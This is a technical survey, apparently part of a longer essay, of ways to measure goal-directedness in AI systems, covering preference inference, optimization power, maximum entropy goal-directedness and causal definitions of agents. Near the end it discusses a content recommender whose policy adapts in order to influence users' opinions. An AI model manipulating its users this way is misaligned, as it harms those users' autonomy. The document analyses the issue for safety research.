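### Goals and errors of planning

Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent usually makes the best move for its goal and that its errors are random. But people often make systematic errors, and an AI system might too. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer can infer about a system's preferences without assuming that it plans well.

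A robot sits in room A for five steps, then moves to room C and stays there. It may want to be in C but be slow to start, it may want to do exactly what it did, or it may want to stay out of C but be very bad at doing so.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system as two parts, a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the system's skill and biases. A pair fits the policy π if p(R) = π. For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner that gives p(R) = π, such as one that ignores the reward function and always outputs π. So even someone who knew exactly what the system would do in every situation couldn't rule out any reward function.

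An obvious response is to prefer the simplest pair that fits. Their main result is that this doesn't work, because three absurd pairs are always close to the simplest:

- a planner that outputs π whatever the reward, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each action in π and 0 for all others;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for each action in π and 0 for all others.

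The proof starts with the simplest pair that fits. Running that pair's planner on its reward function produces π, so the shortest program for π is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for the pair. A short piece of code can then build each of the three absurd pairs from π. If the simplest pair takes 1,000 bits to describe and the extra code for both steps takes 50, each absurd pair takes at most 1,050.

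Two of these pairs match ideas already discussed. A planner that ignores its reward is a device, and a reward for doing whatever the policy does is the made-to-measure utility function. The third pair describes a system that tries to avoid every action it takes and always fails.

A separate problem is that the pair (p, R) we would consider reasonable has a counterpart with both signs reversed. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward and then plans as p does. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so (−p, −R) fits the behaviour whenever (p, R) does. The two programs differ in length by little more than a minus sign. A prior that halves the weight for each extra bit would favour the shorter program even if the difference were one bit, but which program is shorter can depend on the programming language. "Take the action with the highest value" is no simpler than "take the action with the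 lowest value". Simplicity therefore gives no dependable reason to think that the idle robot likes room C rather than hates it.

This could matter a great deal for an AI system that tries to learn what people want by watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy such a system adopts, there is some reward function for which its loss, compared with the best policy, is at least half the largest possible loss. Without further assumptions, the system can't use the person's behaviour to rule out that reward function as the true one.

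Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the reasonable pair is much more complicated than the absurd ones. A planner that captures human biases must specify the exact size of each bias and account for differences such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are errors. In Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's 1974 study of Allais's gambles, subjects disagreed about what was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If Armstrong and Mindermann are wrong, the reasonable pair may be as simple as the others, but simplicity would still not distinguish it from them.

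#### Attempts to rescue simplicity

Armstrong and Mindermann consider several replies, including counting running time as well as length. The planner that ignores its reward takes no longer than the policy, so counting time doesn't exclude it. The planner that compares immediate rewards has to run the policy once for each possible action, which makes it four times slower in a grid with four moves. But if each doubling of running time counts as one extra bit, that adds only two bits. A planner that can read the reward function's code can avoid most of this extra time by finding the policy in that code and running it once.

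Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward also fails, because the first absurd pair has the simplest possible reward and the other two have very simple planners. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but it doesn't exclude combinations of them. Someone could use the first pair in some situations and the second in the rest, and so divide the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

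A more natural reply is that people work out one another's goals all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and which behaviour is roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions*, and argue that nobody could learn them from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions would let an observer infer the rest from enough data. One project they consider promising starts with a nearly rational planner and lets it adapt to fit a system with systematic biases.

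Orseau and colleagues make a normative assumption of this kind when they allow only planners that usually choose well. They infer that the system on the 66-step route had the goal of reaching the blue balloon, but their calculation leaves out the possibility that it was trying to avoid the balloon and failing. The assumption is sensible for a toy grid but harder to justify for a language model, which may fail at a task because it was aiming at something else.

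Looking inside a system might settle some of these cases. In another example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a strong poker hand against Bob, who is playing very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want to win his money or to flatter him by letting him win. One program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* one half. Both programs call in this hand, but reading them would reveal opposite goals. This method relies on labels such as "chance of winning" meaning what they appear to mean, and brains have no such labels.

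### When the shorter description is of the world

John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) shows that maximising expected utility is equivalent to making the world, rather than the agent's behaviour, easier to describe in a suitably chosen code. In Wentworth's example, the code has short names for states of the world with a house and long names for states with piles of lumber, so turning the lumber into a house shortens the description.

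To build such a code for a utility function U, assign each outcome x the probability

P(x) = 2^U(x) / Σ 2^U(y),

where the sum runs over all outcomes y. These probabilities don't say what will happen. They only determine the code, in which x takes −log₂ P(x) bits, and this equals a constant minus U(x). Each extra unit of utility therefore makes the description one bit shorter.

Suppose the outcome is the room where the robot finishes, and C has a utility of 2 while A and B have 0. The formula gives C a probability of 4/6 and the other rooms 1/6 each, so C takes 0.58 bits to describe and A or B takes 2.58. A robot that always finishes in C has an average description length of 0.58 bits. One that finishes in each room equally often has an average of 1.92 bits. The difference of 1.33 is also the difference between the two robots' expected utilities.

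Some utility functions, such as one that counts paperclips, have no upper limit, but a description can't be shorter than zero bits. In the comments on Wentworth's post, Rohin Shah explains that more paperclips need a larger world, which takes more bits to describe before optimisation, so there is more room to shorten the description. For infinite worlds, Wentworth measures the description length of each outcome relative to a reference point.

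Wentworth hopes that the equivalence will give goals a firmer mathematical basis, partly because it splits a goal into making the world more predictable and making it resemble a chosen model. But the equivalence holds for every utility function, so it can't tell us whether a system has a goal. For example, if a utility function rewards only the circling robot's exact history, the matching code gives that history the shortest description, so the robot counts as minimising the description length of its world. Orseau and colleagues would also count the length of the utility function's own description, which makes this a poor explanation of the robot's behaviour.

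An objection by a commenter called localdeity shows how much the two lengths can differ. Suppose the world has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and someone hates a random quarter of them and likes the rest equally. Picking out one state from the whole set takes 100 bits, and picking out one of the liked states takes 99.58. Achieving this goal would therefore shorten the description of the world by less than half a bit, but stating it would take about 10³⁰ bits, because the hated states follow no pattern. The commenter accepts that most real goals are more demanding than this one.

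## Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Hitting a target is better evidence of aim when the target is small. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) turns this idea into a measurement. An observer ranks all possible outcomes by how well they serve a goal, then finds the fraction f that are at least as good as the one that occurred. The amount of optimisation is log₂(1/f) bits. The second best of eight outcomes counts as 2 bits, because f is 2/8, and the best of 1,024 counts as 10 bits.

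The robot in the three-room building has 59,049 possible ten-step runs from room A. If the goal is to spend time in room C, only one run spends all ten steps there, so a robot that goes straight to C and stays scores 15.8 bits. The idle robot sits in A for five steps, then spends five in C. Of the possible runs, 12,585 spend at least five steps in C, so the idle robot scores 2.2 bits. A robot that moved at random would do at least as well in about one run in five.

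A high score doesn't prove that anything was aiming at the outcome. If 30 coin tosses produce a random-looking string, a hypothetical mind that wanted exactly that string would have achieved 30 bits of optimisation. Yudkowsky therefore requires that stating what the mind wants, and how powerful it is, also shortens the description of other events. This condition is close to the one that Orseau and colleagues later formalised. There must also be no better description that leaves goals out. For example, a coin that always lands heads can be described more simply without giving it a goal.

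A commenter on the post observed that a low score can even be evidence against optimisation. If any optimiser in the area would have scored at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome suggests that there was no optimiser, even though chance alone would produce a result at least that good only once in 1,024 times.

The measure also needs a baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) suggests weighting each outcome by its probability if the system does nothing or takes some default action. A score of two bits then means the default would have done at least as well a quarter of the time. One commenter points out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but scores the same in both places if all outcomes count equally. The weights fix this only if someone can say how likely the taco was by default, which the commenter considers most of the problem.

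Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the outcomes. Getting the second best of three should probably count for more when it is nearly as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. But a score that uses the sizes of utilities shouldn't change when someone doubles them all, since the doubled numbers represent the same preferences. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring every utility relative to the worst outcome's, but the score then depends on how bad that outcome is, even if it could never happen. Wentworth's method of turning utilities into description lengths doesn't help either, because doubling the utilities doubles the number of bits.

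### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, avoid this problem by scoring how well a goal predicts a system's actions. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is based on Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. A tester calculates it in four steps:

1. Write the goal as a utility function, and work out every level of average utility that some policy could reach.
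2. For each level, find the most random policy that reaches it. The measure of randomness is *entropy*, which is highest when all actions are equally likely.
3. From these policies, pick the one that best predicts the system, meaning that it gives the system's actual actions the highest average log-probability.
4. Subtract the log-probability that uniform guessing would give them.

In symbols,

MEG(π) = max over m of E[ Σ ( ln m(aₜ) − ln(1/nₜ) ) ],

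where m ranges over the policies found in step 2, nₜ is the number of actions available at step t, the sum runs over the steps, and E is the average over runs of the system's own policy π.

The first step includes every level of success, so a system can count as pursuing a goal without achieving it perfectly. The second step stops the tester from assuming anything about the system except how well it achieves the goal. Without this step, the tester could use the system's own policy as the prediction, and every deterministic system would get the highest possible score for every goal.

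In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid with cheese to its left or right, each with probability ½. The mouse can see where the cheese is, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The most random way to succeed with probability q is to go towards the cheese with probability q, whichever side it is on. A mouse that always found cheese on the left, but only 60% of the time on the right, would also succeed 80% of the time, but its policy is less random, so the second step excludes it.

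The average log-probability of the mouse's actions is

0.8 ln q + 0.2 ln(1 − q).

The average is highest at q = 0.8, where it equals −0.50. Uniform guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. The unit is the *nat*, the natural-logarithm unit that Orseau and colleagues also use. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable from that goal, so it scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. If the tester had assumed that the first mouse was almost perfect, with q = 0.99, the average would have been −0.93, which is worse than guessing.

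When a system makes a single decision, each policy from the second step gives an action a probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility), where β measures how strongly utility influences the choice. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. The 80% mouse has β = ln 2. With several decisions, the formula also accounts for the utility the system can expect to gain later. To find the best β, the tester raises it if the real system gets more utility than the predicted one and lowers it if the real system gets less.

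MEG can distinguish goal pursuit from some kinds of ability. The table shows MEG applied to five robots that each take ten steps from room A, with time in room C as the goal.

| Robot | Average steps in C | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to C and stays | 10 | 10.99 |
| Has poor wheels but always tries for C | 4.1 | 10.99 |
| Sits in A for five steps, then goes to C and stays | 5 | 0.59 |
| Circles through B, C and A | 3 | 0.03 |
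| Moves at random | 3⅓ | 0 |

The robot with poor wheels spends less time in C than the idle robot, but it gets the highest possible score because it always makes the best available choice. The idle robot scores only 0.59 because each policy that MEG uses for this goal has the same probability of going to C at every step, and the best of them sets that probability to one half. If the tester scored only the last five steps, the idle robot would get 5 × ln 3 = 5.49, the maximum for five steps.

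### What the score depends on

Multiplying a utility function by any nonzero number, or adding a constant, leaves MEG unchanged. If the cheese is worth 10 instead of 1, and missing it −10 instead of −1, the most random policy that finds the cheese 80% of the time stays the same and β becomes ten times smaller. MacDermott and colleagues contrast this with a common method from inverse reinforcement learning, which uses the exponential formula with a fixed β. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, doubling the utilities under that method raises the average log-probability from −0.13 to −0.018, although the mouse behaves the same.

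Multiplying by −1 leaves the score unchanged too, so a mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19 for the goal of getting it. MEG therefore cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite, the same problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found. MacDermott and colleagues mention the simple fix of making the score negative whenever a system does worse than random. This assumes that a system does better than chance at its actual goal.

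MEG ranges from 0, the score for uniformly random behaviour, to the sum of ln nₜ over all the decisions, which a system reaches if it follows the only optimal policy. This upper limit grows with the number of decisions and options, so a robot that scores 10.99 over ten steps isn't necessarily more goal-directed than a mouse that scores 0.69 on a single choice. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for goal-directed behaviour over random behaviour, and a longer task gives more opportunity to collect it.

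The paper also proves that a system scores 0 for any goal its actions can't affect. If every policy has the same expected utility, the only policy left after the second step is uniform guessing, and subtracting its score from itself leaves 0. For example, a robot scores 0 for the goal of having the sun rise, because it can't affect the sunrise.

However, MEG compares a goal only with random choice, whereas Orseau and colleagues compare it with a simple mechanical rule. If someone has bet on heads, a coin that always lands heads gets the full 0.69 for the goal of making that person win, the same score as the mouse that always finds the cheese. Levine asks what increases as we go from a thermostat to a chess program to a human being. MEG can't be the whole answer, because a thermostat would also score well for keeping a room between 19 and 21 degrees.

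### When the goal is unknown

A tester may suspect that a content recommender is trying to change its users' preferences, but not know in which direction. In such cases, MacDermott and colleagues calculate MEG for a set of utility functions and take the highest score. The set might contain every utility function of a chosen variable. If that variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three: the mouse prefers getting it, prefers not getting it, or is indifferent.

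The variables used to define a goal sometimes have to include the system's instructions. Suppose a robot is told to go to room B or room C, chosen at random, and always obeys. It seems to have no preference between B and C if the tester considers only goals about rooms, but the goal "be in the room named in the instruction" predicts every move. The same would apply to an assistant that does whatever its user asks.

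For larger problems, the tester can represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust it step by step to improve the prediction. This search may stop at parameter values that no small change improves, even though better ones exist, so its result is only a lower bound on the true score.

#### Intermediate goals

Pursuing a distant goal usually means pursuing nearer ones first. Suppose a robot charges its battery tonight so that it can finish a job tomorrow, and tonight's choice affects the job only through the battery. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, when the score for a variable is the highest over all utility functions of that variable, the robot's score for the battery is at least as high as its score for the job.

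The proof turns any utility function for the job into one for the battery. Suppose finishing the job is worth 1 and failing is worth 0, and the robot finishes with probability 0.9 on a full battery and 0.2 on an empty one. Then a full battery gets a utility of 0.9 and an empty one gets 0.2. Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so both have the same most random policies and make the same predictions. Some other utility function for the battery may predict even better, so the highest score for the battery is at least as high as the highest score for the job.

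This is useful to a tester who doesn't have time to wait for the distant outcome. MacDermott and colleagues write that an agent that is goal-directed about next week must also be goal-directed about tomorrow. But it also means that a tester can't use MEG to find out whether the robot values a full battery for its own sake. They call such goals "pseudo-terminal" because they look like final goals.

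The condition matters because, without it, the robot could score highly for the job and poorly for the battery. For example, if the robot sometimes needs a full battery and sometimes an empty one, perhaps because a technician has to replace it, the effect of tonight's choice on the job doesn't depend on the battery alone.

### Why easier goals give lower scores

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between the two corners. On each move, wind has a 30% chance of pushing the system one extra square upwards. Each step is worth 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

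In the first experiment, the system followed the optimal policy but chose a random action with probability ε. As ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and then 0.9, its score for the actual reward fell from 2.4 to 0.20 and then 0.008. The researchers also searched for the utility function over squares that best predicted each policy. The best score they found fell from 26.1 to 2.9 and then 0.09 at the same values of ε, so a nearly random policy doesn't look as if it is pursuing any goal.

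The scores of 2.4 and 26.1 are far apart even though both describe the same policy, which is optimal nine times in ten. A probable reason is that in MEG's model, mistakes that lose more reward are rarer, whereas this system makes large and small mistakes equally often. Random moves beside a cliff lose a lot of reward, so the most random policy with the same total reward makes many more mistakes than the real system and predicts it badly. The search could find a utility function that penalises those mistakes less.

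The second experiment used optimal policies but extended the goal region from one square to two, three and four, which made the task easier.

| Length of goal region | MEG for the actual reward | Highest MEG the search found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward roughly halved, though it rose slightly at the last step. Easier goals tend to score lower because more policies succeed at them, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at them. Suppose a robot takes one step from room A and always goes to C. If the goal is to be in C, the goal predicts the robot's move with certainty, and the score is ln 3 = 1.10. If the goal is to be in B *or* C, the most random successful policy chooses each room with probability ½, so the score is ln 3 − ln 2 = 0.41.

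The search results in the last column stayed high because the optimal policy kept heading for the nearest part of the larger region. A utility function that rewards only those squares is harder to satisfy by accident and predicts the route better. In the first row, the search produced a lower score than the actual reward did, which can happen because the search gives only a lower bound on the highest score over many utility functions. The true highest score should be at least as high as the score for any one of them.

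The best-scoring goal may be narrower than the one the designer intended. In this experiment, a system that was optimal for any of four squares seemed to be aiming only for the nearest ones. A tester who didn't know the reward would have no reason to guess that the other squares were equally good.

### What the goal may refer to

MEG's most important limitation is that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the utility function can include the system's own actions. For any such policy, there is a utility function that rewards only the actions the policy takes. Following the policy is then the only way to be optimal, and MEG gives its highest value to any uniquely optimal policy.

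For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model against the text it outputs wouldn't be very insightful. Suppose a model chooses each word-fragment from a vocabulary of 50,000 and always picks the most likely one. Each fragment adds ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats, so a reply of 100 fragments scores about 1,082 nats. A program with the same vocabulary that printed the letter "a" 100 times would get the same score. If the model sometimes picks a less likely fragment, the score is lower but still measures only how predictable the text is.

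A tester can instead score the text by its consequences, such as whether a program passes its tests after a coding agent has edited it. Many different edits could make the tests pass, so the goal no longer lists the agent's actions. MacDermott and colleagues leave out actions in this way to avoid goals tailored to fit the agent's behaviour. Orseau and colleagues avoid such goals by giving complicated ones less weight.

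Leaving actions out doesn't always work, because other variables can record them. If the doors in the three-room building always open, you can work out every move the robot made from the sequence of rooms. If a goal can only give each room a fixed value for every step spent there, the circling robot's highest score for ten steps is 0.10, because it visits the rooms almost equally often. If a goal can refer to the whole sequence of rooms, it can be "B, C, A, B, C, A, B, C, A, B", and the robot scores 10.99.

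At the other extreme, a system may pursue something that the tester didn't think to measure. If a robot always goes to the warmest room, and the heating keeps changing, it will look aimless to someone who records only which room it enters. The score also depends on how finely the tester divides the options. Suppose a mouse goes right to get some cheese. With the options "left" and "right", this move scores 0.69. If the tester splits "left" into "walk left" and "run left", the same move scores 1.10, because random guessing is now correct only one time in three. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that MEG measures the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and that a lack of evidence doesn't imply a lack of goal-directedness.

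#### The range of situations

MEG also depends on the situations in which the tester observes the system. If the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that always goes right and a mouse that follows the smell of the cheese both score 0.69 for wanting it. If the tester puts the cheese on the left half the time, the first mouse's score drops to 0 and the second's stays at 0.69, even though neither mouse has changed.

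A small difference in policy can also change the score a lot. Two robots might follow identical rules except at the entrance to a building, where one turns into a maze and the other into an empty hall. The robot in the maze then has many chances to show what it is aiming at and the other has none, so their scores may be far apart. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing a system's surroundings could help to separate its true goals from those that happened to fit its behaviour, but they leave this to future work.

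Even for a fixed set of situations, the tester needs more than records of past behaviour to calculate MEG. They also need to know what other policies would have achieved, which usually means running them in the same environment. This may be impossible for a system that works on the open internet. The calculation may also take too much computing power when there are many variables, and the published experiments were small enough to run on a laptop.

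### Whether the score is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their examples are variations on the mouse and its cheese.

In the first, the grid contains no cheese. Every strategy is then equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing cheese, and they conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. But the mouse has a utility of −1 whatever it does, so there is only one level of success, and the most random policy that reaches it is uniform guessing. The score of every mouse, however it moves, is

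ln ½ − ln ½ = 0.

In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. The score is again 0, because MEG uses only the expected utility of each policy, and here all policies have the same one. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the theorem about goals a system can't affect covers this case, because a modeller could still represent the mouse's moves as affecting where it ends up, but how the modeller represents the moves doesn't change the score.

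In a footnote, Rajcic and Søgaard accept that MEG is 0 when the grid has no cheese. They reply that 0 is also the highest score available there, so all behaviours are "equally goal-directed toward the cheese". The scores are equal, but a score of 0 means that the behaviour provides no evidence of wanting cheese. A better objection is that MEG can't detect that a hungry mouse searching an empty grid wants cheese. MacDermott and colleagues already accept this limit, and a tester could get the missing evidence by putting cheese in the grid.

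The objection about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and whether legal ownership of the cheese would satisfy it. If every outcome in the test satisfies two goals equally, both goals predict the same behaviour and get the same score. More tests can separate some of these goals. For instance, a tester could offer the mouse a different food to see whether it wants only cheese. But however many tests are run, some different goals will still get the same score.

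MEG also tends to give more detailed goals higher scores. Any utility function that depends only on whether the mouse gets cheese is also a utility function of whether it gets cheese *and* what kind, so adding a detail to the variables can raise the highest score but never lower it. If a tennis player happens to win every match by a wide margin, "win by a wide margin" may predict the player's shots better than "win", even if the player cares only about winning. A penalty for complicated goals, like the one Orseau and colleagues use, would work against this tendency, but MEG has none.

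They also want a measure to distinguish between aiming at a goal and being able to reach it. MEG does this for the robot with poor wheels, but not for a system that plans badly. A weak chess player who is trying hard to win will often choose poor moves, and so will score lower than a strong player. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out that behavioural measures in general have this problem, because a system that consistently fails may have the goal but lack the ability. Rajcic and Søgaard think the measure by Everitt and colleagues could reduce the problem, because it first estimates what a system can do.

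The last example in "Measuring Goal-Directedness" has two mice, each of which can smell the cheese and observe the other's decision. Each mouse's choice therefore depends on the other's. This creates a loop, and MEG requires a causal model without loops. The problem comes partly from how the example is set up. If the mice take turns, or react only to moves the other has already made, the loop becomes a sequence of events. A tester can also hold one mouse's policy fixed, treat it as part of the environment, and calculate MEG for the other.

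But that score may change as soon as the second mouse adapts. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing to lead its rival away. To tell which, the tester needs to know what each mouse expects the other to do. Game theory has methods for such problems, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and that the modeller has to assume whether the mice are cooperating or competing. These are serious limits when testing AI systems that work with people and with one another.

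Rajcic and Søgaard therefore conclude that a score measures only how a system relates to the model someone used to describe it, not an underlying property of the system. They would prefer to observe how behaviour develops in realistic simulations with several agents. They still accept the existing measures in suitable settings if researchers make their assumptions clear, and they don't claim that these measures are fundamentally misguided.

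Their conclusion is right about an unqualified claim such as "this robot is goal-directed", but too strong for a claim with explicit assumptions. Two testers who agree on the goals to consider, the available actions and the range of situations will calculate the same MEG for the same system. However, the definition doesn't specify which goals to consider, and for the circling robot that choice alone can change the score from 0.10 to 10.99.

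## Whether a system would act differently if its actions had other effects

Suppose a rock falls into a water pipe and happens to be the right size to block it. If the goal is to stop the water, no other size would do better, so a test that scored only results would give the rock a perfect score. But if the pipe had been wider, the rock would have been the same size and the water would have run past it.

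In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. They use a rock as an example of something that can produce an outcome without acting for the sake of it. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably choose a different price if its customers cared more about price and the firm knew this. A record of what a system has done can't show whether it meets the definition, because the definition concerns what the system would do in other circumstances. A tester has to create those circumstances and observe how the system behaves.

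Such an experiment can distinguish the two robots that both go to room C and stay there, one following a table and the other working out a route from a map. Suppose someone rewires the controls so that, outside room C, the two commands for changing rooms swap destinations. In A, the command "go to C" now takes a robot to B, and in B it takes the robot to A. The first robot keeps issuing that command and moves back and forth between A and B forever. Only the second robot is an agent on this definition, because it changes its commands once it has learned about the rewiring. In A, it issues "go to B" and arrives in C.

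### Changing a mechanism

Pushing a robot into another room changes its position once, whereas rewiring its controls changes how every later command affects its position. Causal models can represent this difference with *mechanism variables*, which set how ordinary variables depend on their causes. An ordinary variable represents what happens, such as whether a sprinkler is on or how green the grass is.

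In the third post of *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn with a sprinkler. The mechanism variable for the grass is how it responds to water, and the one for the sprinkler is Mr Jones's watering policy. If someone replaced the lawn with grass that needs less water, he might well water it less. The experiment tests whether changing one mechanism changes another in this way.

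Kenton and colleagues work through a case with numbers. A mouse starts in the middle of three squares and tries to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that tries to go right gets the cheese if it succeeds and the cheese is there, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left:

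P(cheese) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

Trying to go left gives the remaining 0.30. The table shows how these chances change when a tester alters the ice or the usual place of the cheese.

| Chance that a move succeeds | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if the mouse tries right | Chance of cheese if it tries left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
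| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

In the second row, the tester has moved the cheese, so a mouse that wants it should now try left. A mouse that always goes right fails this test, but one that just heads towards the smell passes. The third row separates the smell-follower from a mouse that chooses its moves by their results. The ice there is so slippery that the mouse usually slides the opposite way, so it should try to go left to reach cheese on the right. In the last row, the cheese is less predictable but right is still the better choice, so a mouse that keeps going right hasn't failed the test. The tester therefore has to choose changes large enough to alter the best action.

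The mouse also has to be able to find out about a change. Kenton and colleagues imagine placing it in the grid repeatedly. The tester changes the ice or the cheese for every trial, waits until the mouse has stopped learning, and then measures its choices over many more trials. If the tester moved the cheese in just one trial, without any sign the mouse could detect, even a perfectly rational mouse would go the wrong way.

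### How the algorithm finds decisions and goals

So far the tester has known which variable is the mouse's choice and which is its goal. Kenton and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding these in a system whose parts carry no labels. It has three steps:

1. Take two variables and hold all the others fixed. Change the first, and draw an arrow if the second changes. Repeat this for every pair, including the mechanism variables.
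2. For each arrow from one mechanism to another, run two checks. The response must continue when the first mechanism's ordinary variable no longer affects anything else. It must stop when the responding variable no longer affects anything else.
3. If an arrow passes both checks, label the responding variable a decision and the other one a goal.

The mouse's choices respond both to the ice and to where the cheese usually is. If the tester arranges for the mouse to get cheese equally often wherever it ends up, the mouse has no reason to respond to the ice. The arrow from the ice therefore fails the first check, which shows that the mouse's position was only a means to something else. The arrow from the cheese passes this check, because getting the cheese has no further effects in this model. If the tester instead makes the mouse slide at random whatever it tries to do, its choice has no effect,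 and it stops responding to where the cheese is. The arrow from the cheese therefore passes the second check too, so the algorithm labels the mouse's choice a decision and the cheese a goal.

The first check can distinguish final goals from intermediate ones, which maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) can't do. For the robot that charges its battery tonight to finish a job tomorrow, a tester could arrange for the job to go equally well on a full or an empty battery. If the robot then stopped adapting to changes in how the charger works, it had been charging only to finish the job.

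The second check excludes things that respond to their surroundings for no purpose. Unlike the rock, a rubber plug that expands to fill any pipe would also block a wider one. But it would expand just as much with the water turned off, when its size makes no difference to the flow.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm gives the right answer under five assumptions. The tester must be able to set any mechanism to any deterministic rule. Every agent must respond to every change in the best possible way, and must break ties in a fixed order so that it never switches without a reason. Each agent's decisions must affect its own goals, and separate agents must not share a goal. The last assumption is that only decisions respond in the way the two checks look for, so the theorem assumes rather than proves that anything that adapts in this way is making a decision. Under weaker conditions,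 the algorithm will still find a decision if the tester can change something that matters to the agent and the agent can respond, but it may also label other things as decisions.

When a person and a robot assistant want exactly the same thing, the algorithm wrongly assigns all their decisions to a single agent. The method also assumes that agents respond in the best possible way, which hides a problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. A mouse that hates cheese and always picks the worst option for itself would adapt to every row of the table exactly as would a mouse that loves cheese and always picks the best option. Experiments can show that the cheese matters to the mouse, but to conclude that the mouse likes cheese, the tester still has to assume that it is good at getting what it wants.

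Kenton and colleagues used this method to correct an earlier safety analysis. In 2021 Tom Everitt and colleagues discussed a content recommender that scores itself on *predicted* clicks, calculated from a model of the user's original opinions. The usual causal diagram suggested that such a system would have no reason to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers would probably fit the click model to past data. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the data would change, then the click model, and then the system's recommendations. The recommender's policy would therefore adapt to how it influences people, which the definition counts as trying to influence them.

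### Thermostats, trained policies and language models

Suppose someone swaps a thermostat's heater for a cooler. When the room gets too cold, the thermostat switches the cooler on, the room gets colder, and the cooler never switches off. The thermostat hasn't adapted, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built the thermostat to switch it on when the room was too warm. The thermostat together with the process that created it therefore counts as an agent.

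They say much the same about reinforcement learning. Suppose developers train a robot with a reward for being in room C and then stop its learning. If they move the reward to room B, the robot will still go to C, but if they then train it again, it will go to B. The training process adapts, so the process and the policy it produces together count as an agent, while the policy alone generally doesn't. The authors admit that including the process of creation may seem inconvenient, but they consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

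This result makes sense for the thermostat, whose purpose comes from its designers. It is less helpful to someone deciding whether to trust a finished AI system, because they want to know what the system will do now. The result only tells them that training would have produced a different system if the world had been different.

Language models complicate the matter because they can adapt without further training. Suppose a coding agent has one command that archives a file and another that deletes it. The user wants to keep some old logs, and a message tells the model that a software update has swapped what the two commands do. If the model is trying to keep the logs, it should now use the command called "delete". If it does, it has adapted to a change in what its actions do without any change to the model itself.

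Whether this counts as a change of policy depends on how the tester describes it. If a policy is a rule that assigns a response to every possible text, it already covers the message, so the policy hasn't changed. But a person who hears the same news could also be described by one fixed rule. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because it is easy to tell them in words that their actions now have different effects. It would be inconsistent to treat a language model differently if it responds to the same sentence. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues also note that people can teach language models some things in the prompt.

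One correct switch is still weak evidence. The model may have learned the habit "if a message says that two things have swapped, use the other one", a slightly longer version of the robot's table. The tester could next say that both commands now delete files. The habit doesn't cover this case, but a model trying to keep the logs should avoid both commands and perhaps copy the files elsewhere. A wrong answer is also hard to interpret, because the model may not have believed the message.

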